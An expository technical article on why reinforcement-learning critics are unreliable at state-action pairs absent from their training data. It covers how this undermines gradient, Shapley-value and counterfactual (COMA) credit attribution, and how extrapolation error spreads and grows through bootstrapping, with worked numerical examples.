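# Why learned value functions cannot be trusted outside their training distribution, and what this means for attributing their outputs

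## What is a critic, and what does it mean to attribute its output?

In reinforcement learning, a critic is a model, usually a neural network, that predicts how much reward will follow from a situation or from an action in that situation. Engineers use critics to train agents, the programs that choose the actions. Training makes an action more likely if the critic rates it above average and less likely if below. Researchers also use critics to explain decisions, by dividing the critic's output among the features of the situation, and to share out credit, by calculating from that output how much one member of a team added to the team's result. Such a division is an attribution, and the part that goes to one action or agent is its credit. All these uses depend on accurate predictions, but the training data supports a critic's predictions only near the inputs it contains.

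### Values and advantages

At each time step the environment is in some state s. The agent picks an action a, receives a reward r and finds itself in a next state s'. Its policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. The return G is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1.

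A critic can predict the return from a state or from a state and an action. The state value V(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in s and follows its policy π. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in s and follows π from then on. V(s) is the average of Q(s,a) over the actions, weighted by the policy's probabilities (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). The difference Q(s,a) − V(s) is the advantage of the action, which is how much expected return the agent gains or loses by taking action a once instead of letting its policy choose.

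For example, Murphy uses a toy world of five squares in a column, where an episode ends when the agent enters the top or bottom square. The three squares between them are s1, s2 and s3, from top to bottom. The agent can move up or down, and it earns a reward of 1 for entering the bottom square and 0 otherwise. If γ is 0.9 and the policy always moves down, the return is 1 from s3, 0.9 from s2 and 0.81 from s1. If the agent instead moves up once from s2 and then follows the policy from s1, Q(s2, up) = 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. Since V(s2) is 0.9, the advantage of moving up is −0.171. The advantage of moving down is zero, because the policy already does that.

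### Two ways of training a critic

Anyone who knows the rules of the column can do this arithmetic on paper. In most tasks nobody knows the expected returns, so the critic has to estimate them from experience.

One way to train a critic is regression on observed returns, also called Monte Carlo estimation. After the agent plays an episode to its end, the training program adds up the discounted rewards that followed each state and action, then adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference between Q(s,a) and that sum. The targets contain only real rewards, but they are noisy because each one sums many random events. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) also notes that computing them requires the whole episode.

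Bootstrapping avoids the wait by updating after a single step. The program moves Q(s,a) towards the target r + γQ(s',a'), where the critic's own estimate replaces all the rewards after the first. In the column, suppose a table of values starts at zero, each update copies the target in full, and the agent repeatedly walks straight down from s1. After the first walk, only Q(s3, down) has changed, to 1. The second walk raises Q(s2, down) to 0.9, and the third raises Q(s1, down) to 0.81. Regression on returns would have filled in all three after one walk. Many critics train on a blend called TD(λ), which averages targets that use one, two, three or more real rewards and the critic's estimate for the rest.

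The two methods evaluate the critic at different inputs. Regression on returns uses only the state-action pairs the agent visited. If the policy always moves down, the pair (s2, up) never occurs, so the critic never receives 0.729 as a target. Bootstrapping also corrects the critic only at pairs in the data, but it evaluates the critic at another pair, (s',a'), to form the target. If a' is the action the agent took next, as in the SARSA algorithm, that pair is normally in the data. Q-learning instead uses the action with the highest predicted value in s', even if the agent has never tried it.

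The gap widens in offline reinforcement learning, where the critic trains on a fixed dataset and the agent cannot test actions in the environment. The policy being trained supplies a', and *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood* (2025) notes that this action may not match any in the dataset. The target still includes the critic's estimate for that action, so an error at one input can spread to others.

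In a table, the entry for a state-action pair that was never visited keeps its initial value, but a network's output for such a pair drifts during training. Every update changes weights that many inputs share, so the output changes even though no reward has been observed for that pair. The output alone doesn't show that it is a guess.

### Training distribution and support

A critic's training distribution is the distribution its training inputs come from. It depends on what chose the actions, which could be the current policy, older policies whose transitions are stored in an experience buffer, or perhaps a human operator. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that have positive probability under it. *LASER* (2026), a paper on offline reinforcement learning, writes this as supp(p) = {x | p(x) > 0}.

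An input outside the support is out-of-distribution (OOD). For a critic, it makes sense to also call an input OOD when it is so rare in training that little or no data is relevant to it. For example, an input with a probability of one in a billion is inside the support, but a dataset of a million transitions will almost certainly contain no example of it. Offline methods work from an estimate of the support anyway. *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization* counts an action as OOD when its estimated probability under the data-gathering policy is zero.

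Elsewhere in the field, the term often refers to a change in the world, such as a robot meeting a floor more slippery than the one it trained on. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish such changes from poor data coverage, which can occur even when the environment stays the same. Poor coverage alone can cause errors in a critic, which Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They say that the size of the error for a state-action pair absent from the data depends on how much similar data there is and how well the network approximates.

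Unseen inputs are of several kinds, and it helps to sort them by whether the agent could ever get there. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for states. They call a state on-policy if the agent reaches it with more than some small probability when it follows its own policy, off-policy if only a different policy would reach it, and unreachable if no policy would. Adapted to a critic's inputs, this gives three cases:

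- **An impossible input** is one that no sequence of actions produces. In the column, an input that marks two squares as occupied at once is impossible.
- **A possible input that the policy never reaches** is one that other behaviour would produce. If the agent starts in s2 and always moves down, s1 is a single move away and never occurs.
- **A rare input** does occur, but seldom. If the agent slips upwards once in a thousand moves, s1 turns up now and then, and the critic has a handful of noisy targets for it.

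The same distinction applies to actions. If an action was never tried in a given state, that state-action pair is an unseen input for Q, however often the state itself has come up.

The cases differ in whether a right answer exists and how one could find it. More data will improve the value estimate for a rare input. For a possible input that the policy never reaches, somebody could put the agent there and observe the return. An input with two occupied squares has no return to predict, so the critic's output cannot be wrong in the ordinary sense. Other impossible inputs still describe a sensible game. Witty and colleagues rebuilt Amidar, a video game similar to Pac-Man in which the player earns points by travelling along line segments, so that they could start it from boards that normal play cannot produce. In their example, filling in one segment before the first move cut the trained agent's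 reward by an order of magnitude. The network consistently overestimated the values of off-policy and unreachable states, while its errors in ordinary play were small and spread roughly evenly around zero. This was one game and one type of network, but nobody could have predicted the errors elsewhere from the network's accuracy in ordinary play.

### Three families of attribution

Attribution takes one observed input and the critic's output for it, and estimates how much each part of the input contributed to that output. The methods fall into three families: gradients with respect to the input, removal or replacement of features, and substitution of an agent's action.

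A gradient method computes the derivative of the output with respect to each input feature, ∂Q/∂xᵢ. A large derivative means that a slight change in the feature would change the predicted value a lot. The method takes little compute because it uses the same backpropagation that trains the network. However, the derivative depends on the network's output at nearby inputs, which may not exist in the task. For example, the agent in the column can only stand in whole-numbered squares, so it is never in square 2.01.

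Removal methods measure how the critic's prediction changes when a feature is removed. This change depends on which other features are present, so the Shapley value, an idea from cooperative game theory, averages the change over all possible combinations of those features. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate it with a parliament of 100 members. Parties A and B hold 49 seats each, party C holds 2, and a vote needs a majority. Any two parties can pass a vote and none can do so alone, so each party's Shapley value is one third, despite the difference in seats.

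For a critic the players are the features. Let F be the set of all n features, and let the characteristic function v(C) give the value when only the features in the set C are present. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ],

where the sum runs over every set C that leaves out i. The second bracket is the gain from adding feature i to C. The first is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of C come before i. The contributions add up to v(F) − v(∅), the gap between the prediction with every feature present and the prediction with none. Shapley proved that no other rule has this property while also treating interchangeable players alike, giving nothing to a player who never changes the outcome, and respecting sums of games. The price is computation: 20 features already make more than a million sets. The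 SHAP method, which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, therefore approximates the sum from a limited number of them.

The formula does not specify v(C), and a network cannot evaluate an input with missing features, so the absent features have to be filled in. Interventional sampling draws them independently of the features that are kept. Conditional sampling draws them from their distribution given the kept features. In both cases, v(C) is the critic's average output over the completed inputs.

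*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) gives an example small enough to check by hand. An agent is equally likely to be in any square of a two-by-two grid, and the features are its coordinates, x and y. The value of moving north is 8 in both squares with y = 1 and 9 in both squares with y = 2. The average value is 8.5 when neither coordinate is known. For the square x = 1, y = 1, learning y lowers this to 8, a change of −0.5, whether or not x is already known. The Shapley value of y in that square is therefore −0.5, and that of x is zero.

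But the agent's best move is north in every square, so hiding y from it would not change its behaviour or its return. The −0.5 explains the critic's prediction but doesn't measure how much the agent needs to know y. Beechey and colleagues insist on this distinction, and it holds for any attribution of a critic's output.

Substituting actions is the usual approach for teams whose members all receive the same reward. An older technique, the difference reward, compares the team's reward with the reward it would have received had one agent taken some default action. That normally takes an extra run of a simulator for each agent, and somebody has to choose the default. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, replaced the extra runs with a critic. Their method, COMA, trains one critic on the joint action of the whole team and gives agent i the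 credit

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(b) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, b)).

Here a is the joint action, a₋ᵢ is the teammates' actions, and πᵢ(b) is the probability that agent i's policy assigns to action b. The sum runs over all actions b available to agent i, with the teammates' actions held fixed. This policy-weighted average is the counterfactual baseline. With a single agent, the baseline is V(s) and the credit is the ordinary advantage.

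Suppose an agent chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their true values are 10, 8 and 2. The baseline is the probability-weighted average of these values, 8.8, so the first action's credit is 10 − 8.8 = 1.2. Now suppose the critic wrongly gives the third action a value of 12. The baseline rises to 9.8 and the first action's credit falls to 0.2, even though the critic's value for that action is still correct. If the agent takes the third action, its credit is +2.2 instead of −6.8.

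Such errors arise easily because training supplies an outcome only for the action the agent took. In the wildfire simulator from *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026), each agent has 20 actions. The critic receives no outcome for the 19 actions not taken at a given moment, and can learn about them only from other moments and through shared weights. *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control* (Huang, 2027) states the underlying assumption that the baseline is accurate in a given state if the agent has tried every action often enough in that state. An agent cannot try every action when actions are continuous, as steering angles are.

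All three families therefore need the critic's values at inputs other than the one observed. Gradients use its immediate neighbours, Shapley values use completed inputs that may combine features from different situations, and COMA uses actions the agent did not take. Only some of these inputs were in the training data. How reliable is an attribution that depends partly on values no data constrained?

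## Why does training leave the critic's values at unseen inputs undetermined?

The training loss measures a critic's errors only at inputs in the training data, so many different critics can fit that data equally well. These critics can assign different credit even to actions that appear in the data.

### Equal losses, different credit

Moghaddasi proves this for COMA-style credit in a few lines. Suppose a critic q learns by regression on n recorded moments, with the loss

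L(q) = Σ (q(zₖ, aₖ) − yₖ)².

Here zₖ is the complete situation at moment k, aₖ is the team's joint action and yₖ is a fixed target, such as the return that followed. For one recorded moment and one agent, let b be an action that the agent could have taken, but that the data never pairs with the same situation and the same teammates' actions. We can define a second critic that equals q everywhere except at this one input, where its value is higher by λ.

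No term of the sum contains the altered input, so the two critics have the same loss. But the counterfactual baseline does contain it, so if the agent's policy gives b the probability p_b, the baseline rises by p_b·λ and the credit of the action taken changes by −p_b·λ.

With p_b = 0.05 and λ = 10, the credit falls by 0.5 without changing the loss. An action with a credit of +0.3 under the first critic has −0.2 under the second, so the first critic would make the agent repeat the action more often and the second less often. Since λ can be any number, positive or negative, the data doesn't limit the credit as long as p_b is above zero. The credit of b rises by λ − p_b·λ = 9.5.

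The proof assumes an unrestricted function class, so the critic's value can change at one input and stay the same at all others. This is possible with a table of values but generally not with a network that shares weights across inputs, and Moghaddasi notes that regularisation and structure can constrain unseen values. The proof also assumes that the targets are fixed. Under bootstrapping, a target can include the critic's value for an untaken action, so changing that value may change the loss, but the target then contains a guess in place of an observed outcome.

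Training can uniquely determine the correct credit for each action if every action has a positive probability in every situation and the critic's error against the true expected returns is zero over the whole distribution. A low error on a finite sample is not enough, because the sample may still lack some actions.

### How many alternatives a sample misses

Moghaddasi also calculates how many. Suppose N agents each choose uniformly among K actions, and the team passes through the same complete situation n times. A particular joint action comes up on any one visit with probability K^−N, so all n visits miss it with probability (1 − K^−N)^n. Each agent has K − 1 alternatives to a given action when its teammates' actions stay fixed. The expected number of these that never occur is

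(K − 1)(1 − K^−N)^n.

With 20 actions and 50 visits, a single agent misses about 1.5 of its 19 alternatives. Add one teammate and the number rises to about 16.8. Each alternative carries a weight of 0.05 in the baseline, so about 84% of the baseline then consists of values for which that situation supplied no outcome. The formula also gives the number of visits that a larger team would need to match the single agent's coverage:

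| Agents | Alternatives missed in 50 visits (of 19) | Visits needed to miss only 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 50 |
| 2 | 16.8 | about 1,000 |
| 3 | 18.9 | about 20,500 |
| 8 | 19.0 | about 66 billion |

A complete situation in Moghaddasi's wildfire simulator includes the state of every cell on a 64-by-64 map and the position and water of each of the eight agents, so the same situation is unlikely to occur twice.

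Real policies are not uniform. A policy that strongly favours a few actions leaves more of the others untried, but it also gives each of those a small weight in the baseline. If the policy gives action b a probability of 0.001, the value of b has to be wrong by 500 to move the credit of the action taken by 0.5. The small weight doesn't protect the credit of b itself, which is calculated directly from b's value. Even for other actions, the protection can fail when the data comes from an older policy, because the current policy may give a large weight to an action that the experience buffer hardly contains.

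### What networks output beyond their data

The proof describes which critics the data permits. A training run produces one of them, depending on the network's architecture, its initial weights and the training algorithm. Researchers have mostly studied this dependence for inputs outside the range of the data.

Much of that work concerns ReLU networks. Each unit in such a network outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the network computes a function made of linear pieces. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained ReLU networks on curved functions and followed their predictions outwards along straight lines from the origin. The predictions became linear almost immediately beyond the training range, where a straight line fitted to them always had an R² above 0.99 (a perfect fit is 1). The networks therefore failed to continue quadratics,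 cosines and square roots. For two-layer networks, in the idealised case of infinite width and infinitesimally small training steps, they also proved that the slope in each direction approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to distance.

A ReLU critic tends to extend the trend it has at the edge of its data. Suppose a car's dataset contains braking forces from 0 to 0.6, and the value rises with force over that range. The critic will probably keep raising the value up to 1, even if the wheels lock at 0.8. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) also starts from the fact that the data contains no information about the true trend beyond its range, so the designer has to impose one.

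Networks with different activation functions can fit the same data but make different predictions outside its range. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks of 64 hidden units on y = x² between −3 and 3. All fitted that range almost exactly. Beyond it, the ReLU network roughly followed the line 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs level off at both ends, flattened near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) proves that this flattening is general for sigmoid and tanh networks. Far from the data, every unit in the first layer saturates, so the later layers receive constant inputs and the output approaches a constant exponentially fast.

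Rocha and colleagues trained 15 networks to fit a symmetric curve using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is standard in transformers. Fourteen of them grew without limit on both sides, which was surprising because a single GELU unit grows in one direction and falls to zero in the other. A network that fits a symmetric curve normally combines units facing both ways, so the behaviour of a single unit is a poor guide to that of the network. At x = 200, one of the networks returned about 1,100, where the true value is 40,000.

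Networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images, often move toward a constant output instead as inputs become less like the training data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports this pattern in image and text models tested across eight datasets. The constant was approximately the best prediction a model could make while ignoring its input, which under squared error is the mean of the training targets. Unfamiliar inputs lined up poorly with the directions to which the later layers respond, so their signal faded from layer to layer until the fixed bias terms dominated the output.

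One of their tasks amounts to training a critic for a single step. The model predicts the reward for each label it could give an image, with +1 for the right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten labels, the average reward for choosing any one of them is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. As the researchers added noise to the images, the predicted rewards for labelling moved towards −3.5 and the agent abstained more often. Abstaining is sensible when an image is unreadable, but an attribution of the predicted reward would be misleading because it would reflect the average of the training data and very little about the image.

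Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead a network. They left Q-learning to future work, so their evidence does not show whether a bootstrapped critic reverts to a constant. According to Rocha and colleagues, divergence occurs in regression networks with unbounded outputs, few inputs and no normalisation, while normalisation layers or high-dimensional inputs favour the constant. They consider the constant more dangerous in one respect, because a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion than an enormous one.

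Many critics now include layer normalisation, which rescales the signals in a layer to a fixed mean and spread. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one such layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide trained network within a finite bound at every input. Without it, some training sets make the output of a ReLU network grow without limit. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) reports that when critics were trained on a mixture of old and new experience, their values diverged on complex tasks. Layer normalisation stopped this by limiting every output, including those for actions outside the data, to a multiple of the size of the last layer's weights.

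Bounding the critic's values bounds the credit only loosely. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 100 and the critic's outputs stay in that range. The value of one unseen action with p_b = 0.05 can still shift the credit of the action taken by up to 5, which is enough to reverse its sign if the true values of the agent's actions differ by only 1 or 2.

All these results concern inputs that are far from the data in some direction. When there are only a few actions to choose from, an untaken action is usually a different case. The data contains similar situations, and it contains the action in other situations, but it lacks the combination. Theorems about distant inputs are of little help here, and the critic's value depends on how the network combines what it has learned about the situation and the action.

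### When shared structure gives the right value

One objection to Moghaddasi's proof is that networks generalise, so no ordinary training run would raise one value by 10 without changing any of its neighbours. This is correct, but it shows only that the values at unseen inputs follow some pattern. They are accurate if the true values follow the same pattern, and the literature describes several cases in which they do.

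The simplest is smoothness. *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function* (2022) derives a limit on how far a wide network's value at an unseen state-action pair x can lie from its value at the nearest pair in the data, x₀:

|Q(x) − Q(x₀)| ≤ C(√min(‖x‖, ‖x₀‖) · √d + 2d).

Here d is the distance between the two pairs, ‖x‖ is the length of x as a vector and C is a constant. If the smaller length is 1, increasing the distance from 0.01 to 1 raises the bracket from 0.12 to 3, a factor of 25. *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood* uses this bound to argue that generalisation is safe within the convex hull of the data (all weighted averages of data points) and a limited margin around it.

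However, the inequality only relates the network's own outputs to each other. For the critic to be accurate at x, it must also be accurate at x₀, and the true value must change little between the two. The second condition depends on the task. The wildfire simulator rejects an aircraft's water drop if a ground unit is within one cell of it. Moving a ground unit by one cell can therefore decide whether the drop happens, so the true value can change sharply while a smooth critic's value barely changes.

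*Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that sufficiently regular functions can be extrapolated stably beyond the training domain, and shows explicitly how the possible distance increases with regularity. It also cites a growing body of work in scientific computing in which trained networks stay accurate much further out than pessimistic bounds imply. This is evidence against distrusting all unseen values, but those networks approximate physical systems whose regularity is often known in advance, which is true of few tasks with walls, collisions and rule thresholds.

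Additive structure is more directly useful for credit because it fills in missing combinations. *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Tang, Makar and colleagues, 2023) considers treatments made up of several sub-actions, such as a choice about each of several drugs. It writes the critic as a sum, Q(s, a) = Σ q_d(s, a_d), in which each term depends on the full state and only one sub-action. Suppose a patient's value is 5 with no drug, 7 with drug A and 6 with drug B. The sum then gives 7 + 6 − 5 = 8 for both drugs together, even if no doctor ever combined them. This is correct if the effects add up, but the three recorded values would be the same if the drugs were harmful together and the true value were, say, 2.

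Additivity would also ease the coverage problem. An agent would need to have tried b with at least one combination of its teammates' actions, not necessarily the current one. At best, the number of missing alternatives in 50 visits would fall back to 1.5 for a team of any size.

Tang and colleagues prove that the sum is exact if the state transitions, the rewards and the policy all separate along the same lines. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. They also derive a necessary condition, but checking it requires knowing the task's exact transition probabilities and rewards. According to *An Investigation of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Factorisable Action Spaces* (2024), the sum is likely to be a good approximation only where sub-actions interact weakly. The rule about water drops is the kind of interaction that makes the sum inaccurate.

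In experiments with a simulator and with clinical records, the additive critic did better than an ordinary one when data was scarce, even though its assumptions did not hold perfectly. Tang and colleagues explain part of this with a one-step example in which the additive values are wrong but the best action still gets the highest estimate. Such errors don't change which action is chosen, but they can make an attribution wrong, because credit depends on the sizes of the differences between values.

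According to Rocha and colleagues, a network can extrapolate correctly only if its architecture can represent the true function exactly and the data determines which of the representable functions is the true one. A ReLU network can represent |x|, and after training on an interval around the corner at zero, it extrapolates the function almost without error. It can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but data that covers only three of them does not determine the other forty-seven, so the network cannot reproduce them. Similarly, Xu and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network, given enough data, learns a linear function everywhere if the training distribution extends in every direction from the origin. In their experiments, the errors were much larger when one input dimension never varied during training.

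### Why a low loss cannot show which case holds

To use any of this, an engineer has to know that the task has the right structure, and the training loss cannot show that. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of x² and 4^(x−1). Both equal 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, and at x = 1.5 they are 2.25 and 2. With some noise in the data, they are hard to tell apart between x = 1 and x = 2. At x = 10, x² is 100 and 4^(x−1) is 262,144.

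They also proved how hard it is to tell such candidates apart. Suppose two functions differ by ε on the training range, as a root mean square, and each of n observations carries Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Whatever test somebody applies to the data, its chance of naming the true function, in the less favourable of the two cases, is at most

Φ(√n · ε / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ε = 0.01 and σ = 1, a hundred observations allow a success rate of at most 52%, and ten thousand allow 69%. Moghaddasi's two critics do not differ on the data at all. Their ε is zero, so the limit is 50% for any amount of data, the same as tossing a coin.

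The limit applies to held-out loss and cross-validation as well as training loss, if the test data comes from the same range as the training data. Holding out some episodes to test a critic therefore doesn't help, because the policy that avoided b in the training episodes also avoided it in the held-out ones. Moghaddasi found critics that predicted the team's returns well but still assigned badly wrong credit.

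Trained networks show the same gap between fit and extrapolation. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network on sin(x) between −π and π and tested it from π to 3π. Its error was 0.3% inside the training range and 155.9% outside. An otherwise identical network, given sin(x) and cos(x) as inputs instead of x, had an error of 0.3% both inside and outside the range. It extrapolated better because the researchers knew that the function repeats and chose the inputs accordingly. If the target had instead been a certain ninth-degree polynomial that stays within about 1% of the sine over the training range, the second network's predictions outside that range would have been wrong by 99.8%.

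Ziomek and colleagues found a similar result with real measurements. They trained models on the structure of smaller proteins and tested them on larger ones. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, did as well as any model on the smaller proteins, with an R² of 0.61, but did worst on the larger ones, with 0.27. Networks with layer normalisation scored about 0.60 and 0.50, respectively. Accuracy on the smaller proteins therefore gave no reason to avoid XGBoost, even though it extrapolated worst.

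Observations from outside the range can distinguish between the candidates, and Aguilar and colleagues show that a narrow strip just beyond the range's edge can be enough if the candidates diverge quickly there. For a critic, collecting such an observation requires taking the untried action and recording the return, which offline training rules out.

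## How does an error at unseen actions spread while the critic is trained?

An error at an unseen action spreads through bootstrapping. When a training target includes the critic's estimate for an action missing from the data, any error in that estimate becomes part of the value the critic learns for a recorded state-action pair. The critic's estimates can therefore be wrong even for actions the agent took thousands of times.

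### Extrapolation error and its causes

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup define extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* as the error that enters a value update when the policy being trained picks an action a' in the next state s', and the pair (s', a') is rare in the dataset or missing from it. They attribute it to absent data, model bias and training mismatch.

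Absent data is the case from the previous section, where the dataset contains nothing similar to (s', a') and the critic's value for it can be arbitrarily wrong. Model bias arises when an action's outcome is random, because the dataset then contains only some of the possible next states. Suppose an action makes a robot fall one time in ten, but the dataset contains only three examples of the action, none with a fall. The critic then learns the value of an action that never causes a fall. Training mismatch can occur even with plenty of data. The loss counts each pair as often as it appears in the dataset, so the network fits common pairs best, while the current policy may mostly choose rare ones. Giving more weight in the loss to the pairs the policy chooses helps only if the dataset contains them.

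### Learning from another agent's data

To measure the damage, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup trained agents to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, without letting them collect any data of their own. The algorithm was DDPG, in which a policy network learns to output the action that the critic rates highest. Another DDPG agent supplied the data in three ways:

| Experiment | Data for the new agent |
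|---|---|
| Final buffer | All 1 million transitions from the other agent's training, with strong random noise (scale 0.5) added to its actions for variety |
| Concurrent | The other agent's growing buffer, with weaker noise (scale 0.1), while both agents train on it for 1 million steps |
| Imitation | 1 million transitions from an agent that had finished training |

They repeated each experiment with five random seeds. To estimate the true values, they sampled 100 state-action pairs from the buffer, ran the simulator from each to the end of the episode under the current policy, and added up the discounted rewards.

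In all three experiments, the new agent did much worse than the agent that gathered the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged from the true values. The concurrent experiment is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and the same transitions. Their performance still differed greatly in every trial, and only the data-gathering agent's value estimates stayed stable. The two agents started with different networks, and only one chose the actions in the data. In the imitation experiment, the new agent soon moved away from the expert's actions towards others that its critic overestimated. The expert had rarely taken those actions, so the data contained little evidence to correct the overestimates.

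Offline training did work when the data covered the task. DDPG learned two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm, from just 5,000 steps of random actions.

### From one unseen action to earlier states

The error begins to spread through the maximum in the Q-learning target, r + γ max Q(s', a'). Suppose three actions are all worth 10 and the critic's estimates are 9, 10 and 11. The errors average zero, but the target uses the highest estimate, 11.

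*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) calculates the size of this effect. If m actions have the same true value, and the critic's errors sum to zero with a mean square of C, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)). If the errors are instead independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the expected overestimate is (m − 1)/(m + 1), which is 0.33 for two actions and 0.90 for twenty. Random noise in the returns also causes such errors at recorded actions. More data of the same kind reduces those errors, but not the errors at unseen actions.

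Algorithms for continuous actions usually don't take an explicit maximum over actions, but training the policy network to raise the critic's output has a similar effect. *SMAC* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which the policy picks an action because the critic overestimates it, and the critic's next targets then include that overestimate.

Bootstrapping carries the error to earlier states, as the column of five squares from the first section shows. The data contains only walks straight down, so the correct values of moving down are 1 from s3, 0.9 from s2 and 0.81 from s1. Suppose the critic gives the unseen pair (s3, up) a value of 2. The target for (s2, down) is then 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the target for (s1, down) is 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62. Once the critic matches every target, the training loss is zero, but its values for these two moves are double the correct ones, even though every reward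 in the data is correct.

For a table of values, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup derive the error of every pair from a recursion. With δ for the error that arises at the pair itself, because the recorded transitions differ from the true ones, it has the form

ε(s, a) = δ(s, a) + γ · (average of ε(s', a') over the next states and actions).

If δ is 0.1 everywhere and γ is 0.99, the total error is 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Frictional Q-Learning*, note that even for methods that keep the policy close to the data, the bound on extrapolation error grows with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 for γ = 0.9 and 10,000 for γ = 0.99. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from adding up errors, as in the recursion. The other comes from δ, which multiplies the mismatch in transitions by values that can be as large as the maximum reward divided by 1 − γ. Actual errors can be far below this bound, but it explains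 why tasks with distant rewards are the most vulnerable to these errors.

### When the error raises its own target

In the column, discounting shrinks the error at each step back. The values settle at the wrong level but do not grow, because updating one entry of a table does not change the others. A network shares weights between inputs, so raising the value of a recorded pair can also raise the value of the unseen action in its target.

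The smallest example has one state and two actions. Every action returns the agent to the same state with zero reward, so all true values are 0. The critic has a single weight w and computes Q = w·φ, where the feature φ is 1 for the action in the data and 1.05 for the unseen action. Let γ be 0.99 and suppose w starts slightly above zero. The steps are:

1. The maximum picks the unseen action, because 1.05w is larger than w.
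2. The target for the recorded action is 0 + 0.99 × 1.05w = 1.0395w.
3. A full update sets the value of the recorded action to this target, so w becomes 1.0395w.
4. The value of the unseen action rises by the same factor, and so does the next target.

After 100 updates, w is about 48 times its initial value, and after 200 it is about 2,300 times. Smaller learning steps slow the growth but don't stop it. The prediction is never more than 4% below its target, so the critic appears almost correct at each step.

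If w starts below zero, the maximum comes from the recorded action instead, and each update multiplies w by 0.99. Underestimates therefore fade while overestimates grow. This growth requires γ × φ to exceed 1 for the unseen action, so with γ = 0.9 the same critic would converge to the correct values.

The growth in w also affects credit. If a policy takes each action half the time, the counterfactual baseline is 1.025w and the credit of the recorded action is −0.025w. Starting from w = 1, the credit goes from −0.025 to −1.2 in 100 updates, although the two actions are equally good. The error multiplies the values, so the differences between them grow too. If it raised all values by the same amount, it would cancel out of the credit.

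Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, call this process self-excitation and extend the analysis to neural networks. They measure how strongly an update at a recorded pair x changes the critic's value at x, written G(x, x), and at the next pair x*, written G(x*, x). For a single pair, the error grows if

γ · G(x*, x) > G(x, x).

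In the one-state example this is 0.99 × 1.05 > 1. For a whole dataset, they combine these quantities into a matrix and check whether its largest eigenvalue is positive. On standard offline datasets, this eigenvalue was positive in the runs where predicted values passed one million. The theory could also predict when a network would break down. In one run, a line fitted to the reciprocal of the values between updates 450 and 500 predicted a breakdown at update 605, which is when the network failed.

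Yue and colleagues attribute the strong coupling to the way ReLU networks extrapolate in straight lines. In a two-layer network, a small change in the output at the point (0.1, 0.2) caused a change about 4.5 times as large at (4, 4). Consistent with this, policies in diverging runs moved towards the most extreme actions allowed. When the researchers kept only a random share of the transitions, as little as 1%, values diverged in every offline algorithm they tested, including ones designed to prevent divergence.

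The analysis omits the slowly updated copy of the critic that many algorithms use to compute targets. It also assumes that the policy's preferred actions have stopped changing, which is common late in a diverging run but not in training generally.

### Why acting corrects the error

An agent that can act will try the action it overestimates and observe what happens. In the column, the critic's value is 2 for moving up from s3 and 1 for moving down, so the agent moves up. It receives no reward and lands in s2, where the critic's best value is 1.8. The new target for (s3, up) is 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62, and the next update lowers the value of (s2, down) to 1.46. If the agent keeps moving between the two states and updating both values, the value of (s3, up) falls to 1.31, 1.06 and then 0.86. Moving down from s3 then has the higher value, and the next update brings (s2, down) to its correct value of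 0.9.

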